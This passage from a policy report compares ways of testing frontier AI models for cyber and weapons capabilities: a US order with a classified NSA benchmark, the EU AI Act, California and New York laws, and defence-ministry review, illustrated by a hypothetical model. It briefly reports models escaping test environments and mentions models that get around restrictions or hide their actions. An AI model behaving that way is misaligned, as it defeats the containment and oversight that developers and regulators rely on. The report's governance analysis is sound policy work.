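A smaller change helped the civilian side. The earlier draft gave the Commerce Secretary a part in developing the benchmark, and the final text specifies that the Secretary acts through the Director of NIST.

### Section 3, step by step

Section 3 of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gives three departments 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to set up the scheme. They are the Treasury, the Defense Department acting through the NSA, and the Department of Homeland Security acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. They must consult the National Cyber Director (a White House official), the President's science adviser and NIST. The order never mentions CAISI. It assigns the work to the three departments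 jointly, but the Congressional Research Service lists the NSA as the lead agency for the benchmark.

Paragraph 3(a) requires the departments to "develop and maintain" a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at advanced cyber work, and to decide how well a model must do to become a covered frontier model. The law firm Cooley takes "maintain" to mean that the process will change as the frontier moves (*AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models*, 2026). Changing it is sensible if testers need harder tasks because models have mastered the old ones. But if the threshold rises just because many models have passed it, Tern could lose the label while remaining just as dangerous.

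The paragraph then gives the decision to the NSA Director. The usual reading, which Washington Technology and Cooley share, is that the Director decides whether individual models meet the threshold. But "such a determination" directly follows the clause about the threshold, so read literally, the Director sets the threshold, and the order doesn't explicitly say who decides whether a given model meets it. The Director must consult the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, CISA and other Defense Department officials. NIST, which helps to design the process, is not on this list, so it can object to a badly designed test but has no assured chance to comment on what the Director concludes from it.

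Paragraph 3(b) sets out the voluntary part. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the definition. If it does, the developer can give the government access "for a period of up to 30 days", subject to rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider threats and intellectual property. The developer and the government can also jointly choose trusted partners, which are organisations that get the model early in order to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

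Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer's planned release of the model to "other trusted partners", though press reports often describe them as coming before public release. If Tern's developer planned to give it to power companies on 1 October and to everyone else on 1 November, the government could have access from 1 September, two months before the public.

The order doesn't specify what the government should do in that time. The Congressional Research Service expects agencies to probe models for both offensive and defensive cyber uses. An NSA team could therefore spend part of September finding out how useful Tern would be for its own attacks.

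The choice of partners has commercial consequences too. A bank with early access can ask Tern to look for flaws in its payment software a month before its rivals can, and before criminals can. The order gives no criteria for choosing partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that NIST publish criteria based on an organisation's function. Publishing them would not reveal how to attack anyone, so it is hard to see a security reason to withhold them.

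Under paragraph 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models. This is narrower than a ban on licensing because section 5 preserves whatever powers agencies have under other laws.

### How the order answers the four design questions

The order's threshold for testing a model depends only on cyber capability, not on who the customer is. The order has no equivalent of NSM-25's paragraph 3.3(d), which kept CAISI from judging national-security uses. If both the bank and the Defense Department buy Tern, the same threshold applies to both sales.

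A Tern built only for the Defense Department fits the scheme less well. The government gets its 30 days before a model is released to trusted partners, and this model might never be released to any. Its developer could still ask for a determination, but the NSA would be judging a model that its own parent department wanted to buy. This is still better than an exemption, because the NSA would at least measure the model against the same threshold as every other model.

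The threshold depends only on cyber capability. If Tern were a poor hacker but could guide a novice through making a nerve agent, it would stay below the threshold. Cooley notes that the order does not address AI governance outside cybersecurity. NSM-25 had planned classified work on nuclear, chemical and biological risks as well. CAISI still looks at biosecurity and chemical weapons under its voluntary agreements, but a bad result there doesn't make a model a covered frontier model.

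Starting with cyber has some merit. Early access is most useful when the people who get it can fix the problem, and a software company can often patch a flaw within a month. A month's warning about nerve agents would do much less good. This justifies focusing the trusted-partner scheme on cyber, but not the lack of a threshold for weapons.

The second question, who runs the tests and sets the threshold, has a short answer on paper: the NSA does both, with advice from others. (Critics object to one agency acting as both standard-setter and judge, and some have proposed outside assessors.)

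The departments share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so Tern's developer might learn that its model is covered without learning which abilities put it over the threshold. It then couldn't easily remove those abilities or write a safeguard aimed at them. The order allows the NSA to give developers a version of its findings that their staff may lawfully see, as the NNSA did for Claude's nuclear classifier, but doesn't require it to.

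On paper, the result has very few consequences. The developer of a covered model is invited to share it and to help pick partners, and may decline both. The order creates no power to delay a release and no penalty for refusing.

### The framework of August 2026

Officials finished the voluntary framework at the start of August, but the White House had not published it by 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). Outsiders know its terms mostly through people who were briefed on it. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a scheme for testing models' hacking abilities, in line with the order. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework covers closed-source models that are "state-of-the-art" and present "national-security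 risks", though Nolan's source said it did not clearly define either term. "National-security risks" could include more than hacking.

Open-weight models appear to fall outside it, though the order makes no such distinction. The omission is awkward because nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded. If Tern's developer planned to publish the model's weights, a test before release would matter more than for a closed model, where the developer can still add safeguards or cut off a customer. Leaving out open-weight models may matter less in practice, because the ones that worry Washington most are Chinese and their developers would be unlikely to volunteer them to the NSA. The agency can also download them once they are published, though by then attackers can too.

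The reported terms also say that companies should submit models that are close to launch-ready, so that unfinished versions aren't tested. But by then, a developer may have been using the model internally for months. During the review, the model is kept in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and the company's employees have only limited access to it. Nolan takes this to mean that a company might have to restrict its own use of an unreleased model while the government evaluates it.

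Nolan also reports that several administration officials will run the review together. If so, the framework loses some of the speed that a single decision-maker was supposed to provide. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reports that later that month the NSA's deputy director still wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part.

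### Can a developer refuse?

Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute think tank, made the best-known objection to the order on the day Trump signed it: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." To decide whether a model is covered, the NSA uses a benchmark that the developer can neither see nor contest. Koopman's point is strongest for models that are already on sale or free to download, because the NSA can test those without asking the developer. For an unreleased model, the agency would normally need the developer's help to run its benchmark.

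Developers could face pressure to take part. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warns that voluntary schemes tend to become a standard that everyone expects companies to meet, especially once their competitors have joined. Suppose Tern's developer declines, and criminals then use Tern to rob a bank. A court, an insurer or a journalist will ask why the developer skipped a test that its rivals took.

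The government is also a large customer. Three days after signing the order, Trump told national-security agencies in a memorandum to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. A developer that hopes to win contracts for this work has a reason to stay on good terms with the NSA.

Officials can also go beyond disapproval. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, and suggests that Congress consider how such actions affect companies' compliance with the order. A company that has seen this happen to a competitor may well prefer a month of testing to that risk. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, another think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" taking shape behind closed doors.

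The reply is that the law clearly does not make participation mandatory, and Cooley adds that the order creates no new civil liability. With the cut to 30 days, a company that joins may also lose no time. Some critics worry instead that developers will find it too easy to refuse. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

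The reply is correct about the law, but Koopman and Thierer are mostly objecting to pressure, and the Anthropic case is good evidence that the largest American developers face it. The pressure is weaker on other developers. A foreign developer might face trouble at home for giving its model to an American spy agency, as Ropes & Gray points out. Nolan found that small American developers worry instead about being left out, because customers might come to prefer models that look "government-approved".

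If a model can break into banks, there is a good case for testing it even if its developer would rather refuse. But an informal obligation has no published criteria or appeals process, so a developer can't tell whether a request is reasonable or challenge one that isn't. Representative Lori Trahan, who is co-sponsoring a bill for civilian-led oversight, wants AI governance in an agency "where it can be seen and questioned". Thierer wants less regulation and Trahan wants more, but both object to how much of this scheme happens in private.

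### The accord of 29 September 2026

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, was not among them. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

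- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of the above and makes sure that the company fixes what they identify.

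The clause on hacking followed several incidents in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached outside their test environments. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

The accord covers biological and chemical risks, which the June order leaves out. But it mainly addresses a company's controls, whereas the NSA's benchmark measures what a model can do. An auditor could find that Tern's developer monitors the model carefully and fixes problems promptly, and still not know whether Tern can break into a military network. None of the accord's four layers includes a government tester or a channel for classified findings. The accord therefore supplements the order but doesn't replace any part of it.

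The pact has no legal force either. Trump called it "morally binding" and wanted companies to police themselves. The text says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had signed the pact, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". Trump was also considering a 10-person board to police the safety of AI tools, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

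Five days later Trump chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a new AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force". The Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the task force will consult consumers, religious organisations and public interest groups as well as AI companies. But Clayton mainly oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, so his appointment moved AI policy further towards the security side of government.

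### Reports of a secret regime

By December 2026 officials appeared to be using the tests for more than the order describes. VandeHei reported on 6 December that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them down, and that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models". If that is right, some developers have faced something close to the preclearance that paragraph 3(c) does not authorise. But VandeHei doesn't name the models or sources, or explain what legal power officials used, so the report is weak evidence about how often this happens.

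The same article describes a dispute over encryption in more detail. Since the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had been telling the NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break it. The companies had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly because it feared China would steal it. VandeHei could not establish whether all of them had paused. OpenAI and Anthropic have since said publicly that their researchers independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat and don't affect newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

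On 8 December, the NSA denied that it was slowing AI down (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). But it did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*). The denial does not rule out such a request, since an official could believe that pausing one branch of mathematics does not slow AI.

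This episode is probably the best practical argument for a security lead. Few people outside the NSA could judge how close the companies were to breaking a widely used code, or how much a foreign government would gain from the work. The episode also bears on the agency's conflict of interest, since the NSA breaks codes itself and could use a secret weakness. It issued a public warning sooner than even the companies had expected, then published guidance on how to move to safer encryption. But this is only one case, and the companies already knew about the weaknesses, so the NSA could not have counted on keeping them secret. If its own testers had found the flaw while running Tern through a classified benchmark, the NSA would have had much more control over whether to warn anyone.

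## A legal duty on every developer, with protected reporting for sensitive findings

CAISI and the NSA both depend on developers agreeing to have their models tested. In the third design, a legislature requires every developer of a sufficiently capable model to test it, or let someone else test it, and report the results. The law also provides a protected route for reporting results that would be dangerous to publish.

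### The case for compulsion

Voluntary testing can lapse whenever one side loses interest. The White House replaced NSM-25, a Commerce Secretary rewrote CAISI's mission with an announcement, and officials asked two companies to withhold new models from British testers, none of which needed a vote. A legislature can also repeal a testing law, but only in public and with a majority.

Voluntary testing is also likely to miss the developers who most need it, because a careless company has less reason to volunteer. In a November 2026 essay on AI legislation, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that even if most companies behave well, a single one that doesn't can endanger the public (reported in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Amodei has a commercial interest, since a law that requires what Anthropic already does would cost its rivals more.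 But California's legislature reached a similar conclusion in 2025, finding that the major developers had published safety frameworks voluntarily but that not all of them reported enough.

For defence, the main attraction is that the duty can apply to the model itself. If Tern is capable enough, its developer has to test it whether the first customer is the bank or the ministry. A statute can also set public criteria and allow developers to appeal, which would address much of the complaint about the NSA's "covered" label.

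A legal duty has drawbacks. A developer may be less candid with a body that can fine it, and legislatures are slow to correct a badly chosen threshold. The duty also needs an event to trigger it, such as a sale. If the law defines that event carelessly, whether the duty applies can again depend on who the buyer is.

### What the EU AI Act requires of models

Articles 51 to 55 of the EU's AI Act contain the most developed version of such a duty. Article 51 covers models with "systemic risk", mainly those at least as capable as the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the guideline figure for a general-purpose model. The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk.

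Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model does not pose such a risk. Article 53 applies to general-purpose models more widely and mostly requires paperwork, such as technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. Article 54 requires developers from outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it.

Article 55 comes closest to a capability assessment. The developer of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it, including by attacking it as an adversary would, and reduce the risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) includes risks linked to cybersecurity and loss of human control among those covered. None of the five articles makes these duties depend on who the customer is.

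### A model sold only to a defence ministry

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act, reproduced in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, exempts AI systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Under the same article, the Act does not apply to areas outside EU law or affect member states' powers over national security, whatever type of entity a state entrusts with the work.

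If Tern's developer sells it to both the bank and the ministry, Article 2(3) makes little difference to the developer. The sale to the bank places Tern on the market for a civilian purpose, so Articles 51 to 55 apply. Lawyers can disagree about whether those articles would apply if the developer sold Tern only to the ministry.

The argument that the developer still has to test Tern is mostly about wording. Article 2(1) lists AI systems and general-purpose models separately, and Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that it still did after the amendments of July 2026. The military exclusion mentions only systems, while the exemption for scientific research in the same article covers "AI systems or AI models", so the drafters mentioned models when they wanted to exempt them. According to the EU AI Act's *Article 2* and its accompanying definitions, "placing on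 the market" means first making a system or model available on the EU market, which seems to include a sale to a ministry. Modulos' *AI governance for defense across military, dual-use and civilian AI* also takes the view that the duties on model providers still apply in classified settings, but Modulos sells compliance services, so it is a weak authority on a disputed point of law.

The opposite argument relies on the national-security part of Article 2(3), which is not limited to systems. Under the EU's founding treaty, national security is the sole responsibility of each member state. A ministry that commissions a model for its spies could argue that it has entrusted the developer with a national-security task, and that a Commission official who asks for the test results is interfering with it. It would also be odd for the Act to exempt a finished military tool but require its developer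 to send the Commission documents about the tool's most sensitive part.

The Court of Justice has not always accepted such arguments. In *Privacy International* (2020), it held that EU law applied to a national rule making telecoms companies hand data to intelligence agencies, even though the rule's purpose was national security. According to an article on the legal site Verfassungsblog, a future ruling could bring the AI Act's scope into line with the court's case law. The article also notes that national security, which the Act excludes, is hard to separate in practice from public security, which it doesn't exclude.

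A developer that sells the ministry a copy of an ordinary general-purpose model probably has to comply, because the wording favours that reading and the developer is acting as a commercial supplier. A developer that builds a secret model to the ministry's order has a much better claim to be exempt. If its only customer is the US Defense Department, it needs no exemption, because Tern never reaches the EU market.

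Under recital 24 of the EU AI Act, a military system later put to civilian use comes within the law, and whoever uses it for that purpose should make sure it complies. If the ministry gave its Tern-based search tool to the police, the police would have to check it. But this duty applies only after the tool has changed hands, and it wouldn't help much if a thief copied the weights.

### What Article 78 does and does not provide

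A developer's duty to report on a ministry-only Tern works only if somebody is able to receive the report. Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act to keep what they learn confidential. It specifically protects source code and trade secrets, public and national security interests, and information classified under EU or national law. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, and they must protect it against cyberattack and delete it once they no longer need it.

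This is a decent basis for a regulator's confidential file. The Commission can hold Tern's test scores without publishing them, and it can share confidential information with regulators outside the EU under a suitable agreement.

Article 78 does not set up a channel for classified findings about models. Its only rule on security clearances applies when police, immigration or asylum authorities are the providers of certain high-risk AI systems. The technical documents must stay on those authorities' premises, and only cleared staff of the national supervisor may see them. There is no matching rule for general-purpose models such as Tern, which the Commission's AI Office would handle under Articles 51 to 55. The Commission has separate security rules and some cleared staff, so it could receive a classified document. But Article 78 does not require a ministry to send one or the AI Office to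 have people ready to read it, and it does not provide for a classified annex.

A ministry could also refuse under Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows a member state to withhold information if it considers that disclosure would harm its essential security interests. The rule about police documents is therefore a better model for defence than the general confidentiality clause, because under it a cleared official reads the documents where they are kept.

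### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models, along with Article 78, have applied since 2 August 2025, under Article 113 of the EU AI Act. Developers of models that were already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. The European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, but it did not postpone the duties on models.

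The Commission could not enforce those duties for the first year, until 2 August 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes the new powers. The AI Office can demand documents (Article 91), evaluate a model and obtain access to it (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101). It can also make a developer withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

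The AI Office used the first of these powers quickly. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that on 24 August it sent developers formal requests for information, with extra questions about Article 55 for those whose models have systemic risk. Mätzler's firm represents some of these developers and had found the office very cooperative until it sent the requests. The office has also opened a whistleblower channel.

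The Commission may struggle to do much testing of its own. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Reporting duties also help only if developers file the reports. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post, 高 reports. Even if the Act required OpenAI to report the incident, the Commission could not yet have fined it for failing to do so.

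### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, became law in September 2025. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). It applies to "frontier developers", whose models took more than 10^26 operations to train, and most of its duties apply only to those that also have over $500 million in annual revenue. The computation threshold is ten times the EU's, so a developer with an efficient training method could build a dangerous model and stay below it. From January 2027, a state department must recommend updates to the definition every year.

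Under California's SB 53, a large developer has to publish a framework that describes its capability thresholds, and follow it. When it releases a model, it has to publish a summary of its assessments of "catastrophic risk". It also has to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger, it has to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation. The developer chooses its own tests and thresholds, so the law mostly requires it to be open about them.

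The Act has no general exemption for defence. Releasing a model means making it available to a third party, and the Defense Department is a third party, so a ministry-only Tern would seem to need a public report. The exceptions are narrower, but together they matter:

- Catastrophic risk does not include risk from "lawful activity of the federal government". If the department lawfully used Tern to disable a foreign network, that would not count. The risk that someone steals Tern from the department and attacks a bank with it presumably still would.
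- The Act does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. The developer and the department write that contract, so they could include a secrecy clause that makes publication impossible.
- A developer may redact its published documents where necessary to protect US national security, public safety, its trade secrets or its own cybersecurity, or to comply with other laws.

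A developer that redacts information must describe what kind it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and keep the unredacted version for five years. This is useful because an investigator who becomes suspicious in 2029 can still find out what the developer knew in 2026.

However, the Act gives no official an express right to read the full version in the meantime. The Office of Emergency Services can receive confidential summaries of catastrophic risk, limit them to staff with a "specific need to know" and keep them out of public-records requests. But those summaries cover only risks from the developer's internal use of its models. If Tern's developer found the router flaw while preparing Tern for sale, it could redact the details from the public report and keep the full version in its own archive, where no regulator would see it.

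The flaw might not even fall within SB 53. The Act counts a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, and only if the attack could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. If a criminal used Tern's advice to break into routers by hand, the attack would fall outside that definition, however much damage it caused.

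### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that brought it closer to California's law. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley, the Act covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, which is broad enough to include a model trained elsewhere. As in California, the heaviest duties fall on large developers. According to the law firm Davis Polk, they must publish and follow a risk framework and report safety incidents.

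The biggest difference for a hybrid design may be the regulator. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the Department of Financial Services gets broad powers to make rules and enforce the Act. The department already supervises banks and insurers and holds confidential files about them. It could plausibly write rules for receiving sensitive test results, and it would know which of its banks used Tern. But a state regulator can't classify federal information or decide who gets a federal clearance.

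Both states' laws could also lose force. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can't cancel a state law, but a federal statute could, and SB 53 expressly gives way to one. Congress is also the only American legislature that can create a classified channel.

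### Federal proposals

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced on the day SB 53 became law, is the clearest federal proposal to combine a universal duty with classified testing. Within 90 days, the Energy Department would set up a programme offering "standardized and classified testing" of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights. Nobody could release such a system in interstate or foreign commerce without complying. The fine for a violation would be at least $1 million a day.

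The bill has no exemption for defence and counts any access outside the developer's custody as a release, so a sale to the Defense Department alone would probably trigger the duty. So would publishing Tern's weights, which the NSA's framework reportedly leaves out. The department would also arrange classified assessments by independent third parties "to the extent feasible".

Despite the large fines, a developer would only have to take part. It would receive a formal report on the risks and could release Tern even if the report was alarming. Congress would get a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days, with options including licensing. The bill doesn't explain how a developer's uncleared engineers would learn what a classified test had found, and it doesn't divide the reports to Congress into public and secret parts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that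 regards advanced AI as an extinction risk, supported the bill in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) but noted "a handful of small issues".

The bill's last recorded action was its referral to a committee on the day it was introduced, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. It will lapse if it isn't enacted before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

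In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) goes further on consequences. He wants companies to assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test every frontier model for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and other national-security risks. The government could block a release, or even internal use, if the risk was unacceptable. Companies would share key sensitive information with independent evaluators or regulators, and evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees.

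Stanton also quotes Amodei's condition that blocking decisions follow a well-defined process "to avoid arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". That condition is hard to reconcile with a classified benchmark unless the developer, or someone acting for it, can see enough to contest a decision. The principles Stanton lists do not cover a model built only for defence or specify whether evaluators would need clearances.

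Anthropic had published more detailed proposals earlier in the year. Its June framework would have covered models above 10^25 operations from companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending, according to Quartz (2026). TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that a draft bill Politico obtained in October would have let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. SB 53 uses the same figures.

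Another proposal would require CAISI to evaluate models before release but give it no power to block them, and developers could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the requirement's strength would depend on CAISI's staffing. The paper also suggests that, with about five frontier developers, government testers could be faster than a private assessment industry that has to be built from scratch.

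Any such law may become more likely in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass, but Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may be willing to cooperate.

### One finding in three layers

American law already has standard wording for reports that contain secrets. When Congress asks the Defense Department for a report, the statute often specifies that it "shall be submitted in unclassified form, but may include a classified annex". The main text has to be suitable for readers without a security clearance, and the annex is optional. But the wording doesn't specify what the main text has to contain, and an unclassified report isn't necessarily published, so it can remain in a committee's files, unseen by the public.

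An AI testing law would need to add a confidential file between the public text and the annex, because a regulator needs more detail than the public but may not need military secrets. Suppose that a regulator and a security agency test Tern together with its safeguards off. In nine out of ten attempts, Tern breaks into a replica of a certain make of router within four hours, using a flaw that the manufacturer doesn't know about. The ministry uses that router at its bases. The finding could then go into three documents:

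| Document | Readers | Contents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public statement | Anyone | Tern has crossed the law's cyber threshold. Its developer has limited the most advanced cyber functions to customers it has checked. A confidential file and a classified annex exist. |
| Confidential regulator's file | The regulator's staff and the developer's safety team | Tern succeeded in nine of ten attempts against a type of network device. The file gives the time and computing cost of each, how many attempts the safeguards would have blocked, and what the developer has to fix by when. |
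| Classified annex | Cleared officials with a need to know | The make of router, the flaw and the method of attack. Which bases use the router, and whether foreign intelligence services already know about the flaw. |

The bank can read the public statement and decide whether to ask for more safeguards, and the ministry can protect its bases. Without knowing which router was involved, the regulator can check that nine successes in ten justify the claim about the threshold, and can order the developer to act.

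The table leaves out the manufacturer, the only company that can fix the router. Officials would have to send it a separate notice that describes the flaw but omits the list of bases. They should probably do this before publishing anything, since even a vague announcement could prompt attackers to look for the flaw. Once most customers have installed the fix, officials can add the make of router and the flaw to the public statement, while keeping the list of bases secret. A good law would set a date for reviewing the annex, because otherwise nobody has much reason to move anything out of it.

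The division would also depend on who found the flaw. If the developer's own staff found it on the company's computers, American officials generally could not classify the finding. The router and the attack would then be described in the confidential file, which would need much better protection, and the annex might contain only the list of bases.

### Could everything end up in the annex?

A developer has no power to classify its own test results, which partly answers the objection that developers and ministries would put everything embarrassing in the annex and publish an empty statement. A developer can still abuse the other two documents, by redacting too much from the public statement or by calling ordinary weaknesses trade secrets. SB 53's rules on explaining redactions and keeping the originals would help, provided that a regulator could read the originals without first suing the company.

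A ministry is the harder problem, since its officials can classify information. Executive Order 13526 forbids them to do so to prevent embarrassment, but the official who decides may be the one who would be embarrassed. The best protection is a law that lists what the public statement must contain, instead of just allowing an annex. It could require the model's name, the type of threshold, whether the model crossed it and what the developer must do as a result. None of these details would show an attacker how to break into the router. The law could also forbid the sale of Tern to civilian customers until the statement is published, which would give the developer a commercial reason to press the ministry for a publishable text.

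That pressure disappears if Tern has no civilian customers. The ministry might also have a legitimate reason to hide even a one-word answer, because announcing that its secret model had crossed a cyber threshold would tell other states something about its capabilities. For such models, a law could require only annual totals, such as how many models the ministry tested and how many crossed each threshold. SB 53 similarly requires the Office of Emergency Services to summarise safety incidents every year in anonymous, combined form. If the ministry had only one or two secret models, however, even a total could reveal the answer, and the ministry would have a fair case for sending the figures only to cleared members of the legislature.

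## Defence ministries applying civilian capability thresholds to the models they use

A testing law is hard to apply to a Tern whose only customer is a ministry, because the ministry can often withhold the results. In the fourth design, the ministry's own cleared reviewers test every model it buys, modifies or builds against capability thresholds that civilian testers and developers already use.

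### Why use someone else's thresholds?

One reason to use the civilian thresholds is that they make test results comparable. If the ministry rates Tern "moderate" on a private scale, its own minister can't tell whether that is better or worse than the models AISI has tested. If its reviewers use the same tasks, number of attempts and computing budget as the civilian testers, they can compare the two results. Suppose the bank's copy breaks into a test network in two of ten attempts and the ministry's retrained copy does so in nine. The reviewers can then conclude that the retraining probably made Tern much more dangerous.

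Civilian testers also check whether a model will circumvent its restrictions. Weapons inspectors have rarely had to consider this, because weapons such as missiles do not do it. Models from several developers have reached outside their test environments, and a ministry that puts such a model on a secret network risks more than a bank does.

A civilian threshold is also harder to weaken quietly. When a ministry writes its own standard, the officials who want the model may influence the wording, and secrecy can hide any concession they win. The ministry can still depart from a public standard that someone else wrote, but its reviewers will notice.

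The main difficulty is that no single civilian standard exists. OpenAI wrote its own definition of "Critical", California lets each large developer choose its thresholds, and the EU's figure measures training computation instead of ability. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* mentions agreements with eight AI companies in May 2026 to put their technology on the Defense Department's classified networks. If the department used each supplier's own thresholds, it could have eight different sets. It would have to pick one set or ask a body such as CAISI to write one.

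Some civilian tests are also designed around users with less expertise than a defence specialist would have. A test of whether Tern could guide a novice through making a nerve agent is useful before a public release, but it is a poor measure of how much Tern would help a trained chemist in a defence laboratory.

### From purchase to retest

Before buying Tern, the ministry would ask for the civilian results and repeat some of the tests on the copy it would receive, which might have fewer safeguards than the public version. Its cleared reviewers would add classified tasks, such as a replica of a foreign military network. If Tern crossed a threshold, a named senior official would have to approve the purchase, and the contract would limit who could hold the weights.

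The civilian score is no longer a reliable guide once the ministry modifies the model. If engineers train Tern on ten years of the ministry's hacking reports, no civilian has tested the result. The ministry would need a rule about which changes require a new test. Rewording Tern's instructions probably shouldn't require one, but further training should, and so should adding a tool that lets Tern run commands on other machines.

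When a unit starts to use the finished system, the ministry also needs ordinary military testing, because a capability threshold can't show whether a tool for sorting intelligence reports misses the important ones. The threshold can still help the ministry decide what permissions to give the tool. If the underlying model is good at breaking into networks, for example, a tool that only sorts reports should not be able to reach the base's routers.

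The ministry would retest Tern after a supplier update, after an incident, and on a fixed date even if nothing had happened. The fixed date matters because testers keep finding better ways to draw out a model's abilities, so they may discover one that Tern had all along.

### When the ministry wants the dangerous ability

The bank does not want Tern to break into other people's networks. The ministry's cyber command may have bought it for exactly that. A rule that every model above the cyber threshold must refuse to attack anything would make no sense for the cyber command, but the test result is just as true of its copy as of the bank's. The same threshold can therefore lead to different actions:

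| What the test finds | The bank's copy | The ministry's copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tern can break into well-defended networks | The developer blocks most requests for attacks and watches for misuse. | Cyber units may use the ability under their normal rules for authorising attacks. Other units get a version that refuses. Guards and access logs protect the weights. |
| Tern can help to make a nerve agent | The developer blocks this help. | The ministry blocks it too, except perhaps for a few cleared staff who work on protection against such weapons. |
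| Tern gets around restrictions or hides what it has done | The developer delays the release or limits what Tern can do unsupervised. | The ministry keeps Tern off secret networks and away from weapons until someone has fixed the problem. |

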